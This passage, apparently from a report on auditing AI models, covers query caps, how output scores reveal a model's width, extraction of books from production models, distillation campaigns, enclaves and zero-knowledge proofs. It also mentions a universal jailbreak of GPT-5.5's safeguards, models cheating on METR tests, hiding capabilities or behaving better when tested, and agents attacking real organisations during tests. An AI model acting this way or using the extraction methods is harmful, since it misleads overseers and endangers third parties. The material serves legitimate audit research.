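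| Does the model have a bad habit that appears in many conversations? | Black-box, preferably with control over the text format | The auditor may not think of the right prompts |
| Does the model favour a particular person or group in rare situations? | Black-box if the auditor already knows whom it favours; no tested method is dependable otherwise | Ordinary prompts may never trigger the behaviour |
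| Did a refusal come from the model or from a filter? | Black-box with filters that the auditor can switch off | The developer has to provide the switch |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Raw scores and hidden layers | Detection is weak, and a developer might fake the internals |
| Is the model lying? | At least one hidden layer | Detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
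| Is the model hiding what it can do? | Fine-tuning | Honest models may improve too |
| Does the model behave better because it recognizes a test? | Editable chain of thought; activations and steering for unwritten awareness | The effect differs between models |
| Did someone plant a backdoor with a secret key? | Outside-the-box evidence of how training was done | Even full white-box access can fail |
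| Did the company use forbidden data or skip a safety test? | Outside-the-box: training data, records and staff | Records may be incomplete or false |

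## What query limits protect and what they cost

A query limit is the simplest restriction a developer can build into an audit interface. The developer might give each auditor 1,000 queries, hoping that nobody can copy a model from so few answers. Many audits would fit under such a cap. Goyal and colleagues gave their simulated auditors between 1 and 3,000 queries and found that extra queries can sometimes make up for missing access. But an auditor who wants to show that a model almost never does something harmful needs many more.

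### Thirty thousand clean answers

Suppose an auditor wants to rule out that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 uses, or more often. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor can rule out *p* with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

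Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model does fail at that rate, an auditor capped at 1,000 queries has about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>). If ten auditors each used all their queries on the same model, about nine of them would find nothing.

A thousand clean answers rule out failure rates above 0.3%. But at a rate just below that, a product that handles a million requests a day would still give nearly 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

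Price is a small obstacle when the answers are short. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million tokens of output for Anthropic's Fable model, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that price, 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1,500, plus a charge for the questions. The cap on queries matters more than the price. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent auditors who have only the public product from getting statistically significant results.

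An auditor who wants the same assurance separately for each of ten languages needs 300,000 trials, and has to start again when the developer changes the model. When the model runs as an agent, one trial may take a hundred queries, so 30,000 trials would take 3 million.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an auditor sends 30,000 rewordings of one chemistry question, the clean answers are evidence about little beyond that question. If the model fails mainly in long conversations, an auditor who asks only single questions may never see a failure. The auditor also has to recognize failures. If a grading program misses half of them, the auditor needs twice as many trials, or 60,000.

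An auditor who deliberately searches for failures can manage with far fewer queries, and might find a dangerous answer on the twentieth attempt. That wouldn't show how often ordinary users would get one. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't put the number of attempts into the formula, because hand-picked prompts aren't a random sample of real use.

### Getting more from each query

Access to word probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose that a model, when asked to help with a crime, begins its reply with "Yes" once in 10,000 times. An auditor who sees only the replies would have to repeat the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "Yes", but would need only one query if the interface also showed the probability of that word.

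The interface has to let the auditor specify the word, since a list of the five most likely words would probably omit one so rare. The auditor still needs to try a wide range of requests, because each probability applies only to the request that produced it. The developer may object that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, a risk Bucknall and colleagues note.

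Another way to save queries is to choose them better. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tried this on audits of unfair treatment. They measured how well a model ranked texts about two groups. If a hate speech detector scores a hateful comment above a harmless one 90% of the time for one group and 76% of the time for another, the gap is 0.14. Their method works as follows:

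1. The auditor queries the model on a small starting sample that covers both groups.
2. The auditor trains two small stand-in models to match the answers so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
3. The auditor queries the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, then retrains them. The true gap should lie between their two estimates, which move closer together with each round.

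On a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, while ordinary sampling, balanced between the groups, needed 5,956. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling 1,748. The saving was much smaller when a larger error was acceptable. For an error of 0.05 on GPT-4.1-mini, the method needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling 212.

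These results weaken the case against caps for audits of this kind, since the new method could have produced all its results under a cap of 1,000. But the auditor needs a model that returns a score and a large collection of texts whose correct answers and groups are already known (about 50,000 in each test). The repeated training also takes a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues admit is awkward for a method meant to help auditors with few resources. The method also estimates an average over many texts rather than looking for the worst thing a model might do, so its 41-fold saving on hate speech can't be applied to the 30,000 figure.

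### Why text is a slow way to steal weights

Developers worry about several kinds of leaks, and a query limit affects each differently. Theft of the model's weights would be the most damaging, but it is the hardest to carry out through the model's answers.

Each token of text can carry only a limited amount of information. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Picking one of that many conveys at most about 17 bits, because 2<sup>17</sup> is 131,072. The 30,000 answers of a thorough audit, at 1,000 tokens each, can therefore carry at most:

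30,000 × 1,000 × 17 bits = 510 million bits ≈ 64 megabytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte, nearly 16,000 times as much. Even this comparison overstates what a thief could take. Ordinary answers don't contain the model's weights, so only someone who had already broken into the developer's servers, and was using the answers to smuggle the weights out, could fill every token with stolen data.

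Researchers have reconstructed some small neural networks almost exactly from their answers, but Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods don't work on large language models. A developer could therefore allow an auditor 30,000 text queries, or many more, without seriously risking the full set of weights.

### How scores reveal a model's width

Some details of a model's design leak much faster. Just before a language model chooses a token, it computes a list of numbers, its last hidden layer, and multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of the list is the model's width, which developers often keep secret.

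Take a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words. If the hidden numbers are *a* and *b*, let the four scores be *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. An outsider who sends three queries sees only the right-hand column:

| Query | Hidden numbers (secret) | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

The scores for query 3 are twice those for query 1 plus those for query 2. Every later answer will also be a weighted sum of the answers to queries 1 and 2, because there are only two hidden numbers to vary. In mathematical terms, the table of scores has rank two, so the outsider can conclude that the width is two without seeing the hidden numbers or the matrix.

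The same reasoning works on real models, apart from rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues found that an open model had a width of 2,048 by collecting slightly more than 2,048 full lists of scores. An auditor checking for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about fifteen times as many. If an interface returns full scores, a query limit low enough to hide the width would make that audit impossible.

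No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of token scores. In early 2024 OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of a few likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers combined these functions to reconstruct the full lists. They needed fewer than 4 million queries to find the width of each of three older models, and fewer than 40 million for each of two versions of GPT-3.5. They also recovered the whole final matrix of two of the older models for under $20 in total. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5.

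OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest defences that include removing users' ability to adjust scores, blocking adjustments in queries that also return probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. They had recovered only one layer, saw no obvious way to recover the others, and knew of no immediate practical use for what they had found.

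Limiting which tokens an audit interface scores may be a better defence than limiting queries. Carlini and colleagues say their method needs scores for a number of tokens greater than the model's width. For a multiple-choice test, the auditor needs the probabilities of only four answers. A table of those probabilities has four columns, so its rank can't exceed four, and the method can't reveal a width of several thousand however many queries the auditor sends. The developer would have to use the same short list of tokens for everyone, because auditors who could choose different tokens might combine their results.

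### Books inside the model

A model's answers can also contain text it was trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on sale in 2025 by giving each the opening of a book, asking it to continue, and comparing the result with the real text.

Most of the experiments recovered a tenth of the book or less. But the researchers extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without refusing. Getting past refusals took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. A cap of 1,000 queries would have stopped the attack on GPT-4.1, which yielded the least, but might not have stopped the others.

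The researchers chose books they already had, so their method can confirm that a known text is in the model but can't be used to browse an unknown dataset. For an author who suspects that a company copied her novel, this "leak" is the evidence an audit should produce. A developer can reasonably want to stop people from extracting its users' private messages, but it shouldn't be able to use a query limit to hide evidence of copyright infringement.

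### Copying behaviour in bulk

Query limits seem best suited to preventing leaks through distillation, in which a copier sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. The copy has different weights but learns some of the same skills. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but object when rivals distill them without permission.

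In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude across about 24,000 accounts. OpenAI had made a similar accusation about ChatGPT in a memo to a US House committee the week before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*.

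The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic made a new accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). The accounts added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba then allegedly used to train its Qwen models.

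The accused companies' side has had less coverage. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common technique and says Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime of copying in September. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang wrote.

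Anthropic has an interest here, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Three US security agencies backed the general accusation on September 8, when they named six Chinese firms, but the exact counts are Anthropic's. Some of the exchanges weren't purely for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers its answers, and Alibaba is said to have also used Claude for engineering and research.

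The table sets these campaigns beside the needs of an audit.

| Purpose | Queries or exchanges |
|---|---|
| Fairness gap to within 0.02, with the method of Hartmann and colleagues | 144 to 340 |
| The same by ordinary sampling | 1,748 to 5,956 |
| Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| The same in each of ten languages | About 300,000 |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | Over 150,000 |
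| Moonshot, reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax, reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Zhipu, June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million |

Copying some of a model's skills takes far less data than copying the whole model. The largest campaign collected 151 million answers, about 5,000 times as many as an audit with 30,000 queries would, but it could not have copied all the weights of a trillion-parameter model. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, together they could hold at most about 320 gigabytes, a third of the size of the weights.

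DeepSeek's campaign in February is hard to distinguish from an audit by size, because it was only five times as large as that audit and smaller than an audit in ten languages. Anthropic says the campaign concentrated on reasoning and on getting Claude to grade other answers. A copier who wants one narrow skill may need relatively few examples. These reports don't give a minimum number or show how much each campaign improved the copy.

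### One copier, many accounts

A query limit usually applies to a single account, so copiers can avoid it by spreading their queries across many accounts. The 24,000 accounts in the February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. Moonshot later sent about 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. A cap of 1,000 queries per account would not have affected the average account in either case, but it would have stopped an honest auditor after one thirtieth of the work.

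Lower caps would still make copying harder. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. With a lifetime cap of 1,000 exchanges per account, those accounts would have run out on the second day, and the whole campaign would have needed about 151,000 accounts. That would have been a real burden, given that one network Anthropic reports ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. But a company can't sell businesses a useful product if it cuts each of them off after 1,000 questions.

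An audit interface doesn't have this commercial problem, because it serves few people. If a developer gave 50 known auditors 30,000 queries each, the auditors could send 1.5 million in total. At that limit, someone would have to set up more than 500 fake auditing organizations to match the February total of 16 million exchanges, but only five to match DeepSeek's 150,000.

The cap therefore works only if somebody checks that the auditors are separate and genuine. This is a modest form of vetting, but copiers have already shown why it is necessary. Anthropic says it tightened verification for security research programmes, educational accounts and startups because people most often abused these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. An interface open to anyone who claimed to be an auditor could be abused in the same way.

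Developers can instead look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Anthropic says that copiers reveal themselves by sending huge numbers of similar prompts about a narrow skill, but an auditor who tests for one rare failure 30,000 times does much the same. The developer could tell them apart if the auditor had registered, but that again requires knowing who the auditor is.

Pattern detection also reduces the auditor's privacy. Carlini and colleagues point out that a developer can catch someone who spreads an attack over many accounts only by pooling all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk. An auditor with secret test questions would have to let the developer's software scan them. Statistical agencies keep a comparable running total, called a privacy budget, but they use it to protect the people in their data.

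### What customers can already buy

A query limit on auditors doesn't protect anything they could get as customers. If the model is on sale, giving an auditor 30,000 more answers would add 0.02% to the number Anthropic says Alibaba took. The developer gains almost nothing by capping the audit, and the public loses the chance to learn about rare failures.

The case for caps is stronger when auditors test a model before its release, but a cap would delay a copier only until launch day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

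Query limits make the most sense for material that customers never get, such as a model the company uses only internally or the raw chain of thought. The copiers in Anthropic's reports went to great trouble to obtain Claude's reasoning, and Moonshot allegedly found a way around protections meant to hide it. An auditor who is given the raw chain of thought already has what those copiers wanted, and thirty thousand examples of it might be worth more to a rival than a far larger number of ordinary answers.

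Even here, the developer could limit how much the auditor reads instead of how many tests the auditor runs. The interface could run all 30,000 trials, grade them with the auditor's own program, and return only "pass" or "fail" for each. The results would total 30,000 bits, less than four kilobytes, which is far too little to train a useful copy of the model. The auditor could then ask to read the failures, of which there would be about three at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A cap of, say, 100 full answers would stop a dishonest auditor from reading every answer by writing a grading program that marked them all as failures.

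Under this arrangement, the auditor would not see most of the evidence. Reviews of models' reasoning helped METR discover that they had cheated on its tests, and a pass mark would have hidden the cheating. An auditor could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the passes within the same cap. The developer could also run the trials on the wrong model, or report a pass where the program had found a failure, and an auditor who saw only the totals would be unlikely to notice.

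## Cryptographic and hardware tools for audits

An auditor who receives only a list of passes and fails needs reason to believe that the developer ran the right test on the right model. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people compute on secret material and learn only an agreed result, can provide that reason. One is the secure enclave, which Anthropic and Google tried with outside auditors. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly on numbers they keep hidden. A third, secure multi-party computation, splits secrets among several computers so that no single one can read them.

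### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an enclave audit whose result the public can check afterwards. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. The audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
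2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a public key, which anyone can use to send it encrypted files. The chip hashes the software and signs the hash, together with the public key, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published software. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
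4. The enclave runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the auditor's code nor the model can tamper with the rest of the software.
5. One overall result leaves the enclave. With it comes a signed certificate that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. A public log stores the certificate.

This design hides the weights from the auditor, the questions from the developer, and both from the company that operates the computer. The certificate proves which test produced the result, but not that the test was good. The developer never sees the test code, so it also has to rely on the regulator to ensure that the result can't leak secrets.

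Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, so both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical control of the machine. In the Gemini pilot, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so readers can choose which certificate to believe. But every extra machine holds another copy of the secrets, and breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

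### What confidential hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on ordinary processors because the enclaves they rented from Amazon didn't support GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. They had to compress their model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to fit. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At that speed, one machine would need over six months to produce the 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each that an audit for rare failures might require.

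The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its own prices ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) imply about 48 times. The enclave wasn't the main cause of the high cost, since the same compressed model ran at only 2.04 tokens a second outside an enclave on the same number of processor cores. Compression also affected what the auditor measured. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model.

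Schnabl and colleagues expected that suitable GPUs could bring the cost down to about five times that of ordinary use, an estimate that now looks pessimistic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured small slowdowns on Nvidia's H100, a GPU with a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested much larger models on the newer B200.

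| Hardware | Model | Speed lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors (Chrapek and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% in most tests; 12% to 24% with one type of enclave across two processors |
| Nvidia H100 (Chrapek and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4% to 8% |
| One B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34% to 39% |
| Four or eight B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
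| Eight B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 11% with inputs of 4,000 tokens, 2% with 32,000 |
| Eight B200s, training (Asad and Grunseid) | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion | 10% to 13% |

The losses vary so much because the GPU calculates at almost full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting what goes in and out. Each instruction from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one experiment, a step that needed about 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long as usual. When the researchers bundled the instructions together, the step took only 4% longer. Traffic between GPUs is also encrypted, and bundling doesn't reduce that delay.

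*EnclaveX* (2026) found that on another Nvidia chip, the H200, the slowdown is large for short inputs and small batches and shrinks as they grow. An auditor who improvises one question at a time would therefore see the largest relative slowdown, but would hardly notice it because thinking of the next question takes much longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly steady gap in speed, although the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

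Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so the lowest figures need independent confirmation. They also assumed the hardware was secure, didn't measure how long certification takes, and used only one machine. A frontier model may need several, and the GPT-2 trial did not establish whether the timing of messages between processors could leak facts about a model. Still, for a model that fits on one machine, a developer can no longer plausibly cite slowness as a reason to refuse an enclave audit.

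The human effort involved has fallen less. In the Gemini pilot, legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

### Proving a score without showing the model

To use a zero-knowledge proof, a model's owner first publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The owner can later prove that a result came from those exact weights, and the proof doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty.

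Suppose a lender's model has two secret weights, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and scores an applicant as *a* × income + *b* × years in work. The lender can prove one score like this:

1. The lender publishes *A* = *g*<sup>*a*</sup>*h*<sup>*r*</sup> and *B* = *g*<sup>*b*</sup>*h*<sup>*s*</sup>. The numbers *g* and *h* are public, while *r* and *s* are random numbers that only the lender knows. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime number, which makes it infeasible to work backwards.
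2. The auditor submits an applicant with an income of 2 (in tens of thousands) and one year in work. The model's score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.
3. The auditor multiplies *A*<sup>2</sup> by *B*. By the rules of exponents, the answer is *g*<sup>2*a*+*b*</sup>*h*<sup>2*r*+*s*</sup>, which is a commitment to the score.
4. The lender reveals the score, 8, and the number 2*r* + *s*. The auditor checks that *g*<sup>8</sup>*h*<sup>2*r*+*s*</sup> gives the same answer as step 3.

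If the lender had claimed a score of 9, it would have needed a different number to pass the check, which it couldn't feasibly find as long as nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. The auditor learns only that 2*a* + *b* = 8, which is also true for weights of 2 and 4.

The proof itself leaks nothing, but a second applicant's score could give the auditor another equation, enough to work out both weights. The lender could avoid this by proving only a total, for example that the committed model approved nine of ten creditworthy applicants. This requires a more elaborate proof, which turns every step of the calculation and the marking into equations and shows that hidden numbers satisfy them all.

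*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to language model inference by cutting the calculation into small pieces, proving each, and merging the proofs into one. Wang says the method can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The method first converts all the model's numbers into integers, so the proof applies to a converted copy. An auditor would also want evidence that the copy behaves like the original.

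The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in audits is speed. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed using them to verify a model's test results, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied them to audits that keep models and training data secret. Schnabl and colleagues describe South's approach as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation it proves.

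zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed around 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one machine would take about 312 days to produce proofs for 30,000 answers. The developer could spread the work over many machines, but frontier models are probably much larger, which would make each proof slower.

Newer systems try to do more of the proving in parallel. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so with enough machines the total time depends on the slowest layer instead of all the layers added together. Its proofs are about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for models up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

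*zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses the harder task of proving how a developer trained a model. An auditor would need this kind of evidence to rule out a backdoor planted during training. Its largest model also has 13 billion parameters. The reported times are sums of separately measured operations on made-up data, not measurements of a complete training run. Encouragingly, a developer has to commit to the released weights only once and can reuse that commitment in later audits.

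### When both sides have secrets

Faster proofs would not hide the auditor's questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them to make the proof. This kind of zero-knowledge proof therefore suits audits in which only the developer has secrets, such as those that use a public test.

Secure multi-party computation can keep each party's data private without relying on a special chip. Suppose three developers have had 4, 7 and 2 security incidents and want to publish only the total. Each splits its figure into three random parts, such as 4 = 9 − 8 + 3, and sends one part to each of three computers. Each computer adds up the parts it received and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 13, but no computer has seen any developer's figure.

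In multi-party computation, adding hidden numbers is easy, but multiplying them requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token. Chrapek and colleagues say the method has practical problems similar to those of homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data and can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing. For now, multi-party computation is useful for simple statistics but not for testing a frontier model. It also can't stop a developer from entering false data, such as 2 incidents when it had 20.

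### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Even a perfect audit is of little use if the developer sells a different version of the model from the one audited. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version that does best in an audit may not be the one customers like most, so a developer could gain by submitting one version for audit and selling another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary label, which would identify it without revealing anything about its design.

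A label works only if the developer applies it honestly. A commitment is better, because the developer can't change the weights afterwards without changing the hash. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the developer also serve customers from an enclave. Before answering anyone, the enclave would hash the model, compare the result with the hash in the audit certificate, and stop if they differed. Each customer could then check that an answer came from the audited model.

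But the weights are only part of a product. The same weights can behave quite differently with new standing instructions or a weaker filter, so the certificate would have to cover the instructions and filters too. Developers change these often, and each change would raise the question of whether the old audit still applied.

If a developer won't use enclaves, an auditor can compare the test version's behaviour with the public product's. The auditor might ask each the same yes-or-no question 1,000 times, using an ordinary customer's account for the public product. If the test version answers "yes" 60% of the time and the public product 50%, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to be chance. But an innocent change in the product's standing instructions could have the same effect, and a change that affects only answers about viruses wouldn't show up in answers about loans.

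Researchers have designed stronger checks that need the provider's cooperation. Anchuri and colleagues describe SVIP, a system that checks the provider's work using an additional "proxy task" that depends on a secret held by the user. A trusted intermediary hands out the secrets and has to keep replacing them, because the provider could pose as a user and learn how to cheat.

Their own method needs no intermediary. The provider commits to all the activations behind an answer and then reveals a few of them. The auditor's software picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the layer before it and the committed weights. It then picks a number in that layer and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Isolated checks would often miss a substituted model, because the differences between models appear mostly in the later layers.

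This takes milliseconds, and in tests on a small image classifier and Llama 2 it always distinguished models that behaved very differently. Even if one check had only a 10% chance of catching a substitute, 50 checks would catch it 99.5% of the time. But the guarantee applies only to models whose behaviour differs substantially, so a lightly altered version might pass. The method also exposes some of the model's internals, because the auditor sees the revealed numbers.

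### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

A case from April 2026 shows how identity can become a problem without any sign of cheating. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

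OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to OpenAI's system card, its published safety report on the model, a "configuration issue in the version provided" prevented AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the fault in the deployed version. OpenAI's account is closer to the events. The difference matters because a fault in the deployed version would have affected customers too.

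OpenAI says the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public has only OpenAI's word for this. The safeguards may well have been sound, but the institute that had broken the earlier version couldn't confirm it.

If AISI had received a version that didn't match the final one, a certificate covering the whole configuration could have revealed the mismatch at once. But AISI would still have needed a working version and more time to test it, and OpenAI could still have gone ahead without waiting for the result.

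Hashes are also less useful when auditors test a model before it is final, which is common in these audits. OpenAI gave AISI a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, a saved version close to the one it planned to release, so that AISI could measure the model's hacking ability. A hash can show whether two models are identical, but not whether they are similar enough for the audit's results to apply to both. Unless the developer finishes the model before the audit starts, someone still has to judge whether later changes matter.

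### Free code or a fixed menu

Benchmarks are the easiest tests to run in an enclave, because both sides can agree on the code beforehand. White-box auditors often want to write new code after every result, and nobody has designed an interface that lets them do so freely while protecting the developer's secrets.

Suppose both sides agree that the auditor's program may return only a test score, and it returns 0.8300096. The score is 83%, but the auditor has used the last digits to report that the model has 96 layers. The developer could round all scores to whole percentages, but a dishonest auditor could still have the program return "96%" instead of the real score.

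Rounding results to whole percentages protects the weights. Each result has 101 possible values and carries less than seven bits, so copying a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take more than a trillion results. But rounding doesn't protect small secrets, such as the number of layers or a training setting, which might save a rival months of work.

The developer could read the auditor's code before running it, but this exposes the auditor's methods, and a skilled programmer can hide a leak in code that looks harmless. Software can't fully replace this review, because computer scientists have proved that no program can decide correctly, for every possible piece of code, whether its output depends on a secret. Even with a perfect check, the developer would have to decide how much the auditor may learn, because a useful audit result has to depend on the model's secret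 weights.

A strict checker can reject any code it can't prove safe. The Gemini pilot did something similar by limiting each side's hidden code to an agreed list of functions. Neither side could run arbitrary code, though they could still combine the listed functions in many ways.

A menu limits auditors to the tests its designer thought to include. In the *AuditBench* experiments, an AI agent exposed one model's secret by making the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. An auditor limited to ordinary chat and standard white-box tools would probably have missed the secret. Auditors could ask the developer to add tests, but each request would take time and give the developer another chance to refuse.

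Developers could also let auditors run any code but see only a limited amount of output. This would allow many experiments, but auditors often find problems by reading details they didn't know were important. An auditor who sees only whole percentages, for example, can't notice a strange sentence in one transcript. At present, the practical way to let an auditor explore freely is to choose someone trustworthy and supervise what information leaves the building.

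The table shows which audit tasks today's tools can handle.

| Audit task | Suitable tool | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Run secret questions on a secret model and report a score | Enclave | No public measurements for models spread over several machines |
| Run a known white-box test, such as a lie detector on one layer | Enclave that returns only a summary | Both sides must agree on the code |
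| Prove a secret model's score on a public test | Zero-knowledge proof for small models | Minutes per answer at 13 billion parameters |
| Add up confidential figures from several developers | Multi-party computation | Developers may enter false figures |
| Confirm that customers get the audited model | Commitment, with enclaves for both the audit and the product | The certificate must also cover filters and instructions |
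| Catch a crude substitution | Random checks on activations | Similar models may pass, and some internals leak |
| Explore a model's internals without a fixed plan | None | Free code can carry secrets out |
| Find out whether staff ignored a safety rule | None | The evidence is in records and people's memories |

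## When the test itself can do harm

An enclave can keep a model's weights and an auditor's questions secret, but an audit can also harm people who have no part in it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's computers, an auditor has to ask a version without safeguards to help with those tasks. Supervising these auditors protects the public as well as the developer's secrets.

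### Models without their safeguards

Developers remove safeguards to different degrees. They may switch off only the misuse filters, in which case the model keeps its safety training and may still refuse. Or they may provide a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI has let outsiders use both kinds. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

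The answers in such a test may themselves be dangerous. If an expert gets working instructions for growing a virus, anyone who steals the transcript has them too. An interface could release only a score, but the experts on OpenAI's panel had to read the answers to judge how useful they were. OpenAI says this kind of access requires strict security.

An agent is a greater worry because it acts while the test is running. Limiting what the auditor sees doesn't limit what the agent does to other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real organizations during tests by the UK's AISI and in test environments built by the company Irregular, though neither AISI nor Irregular intended this.

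### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to break into realistic simulated networks. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner.

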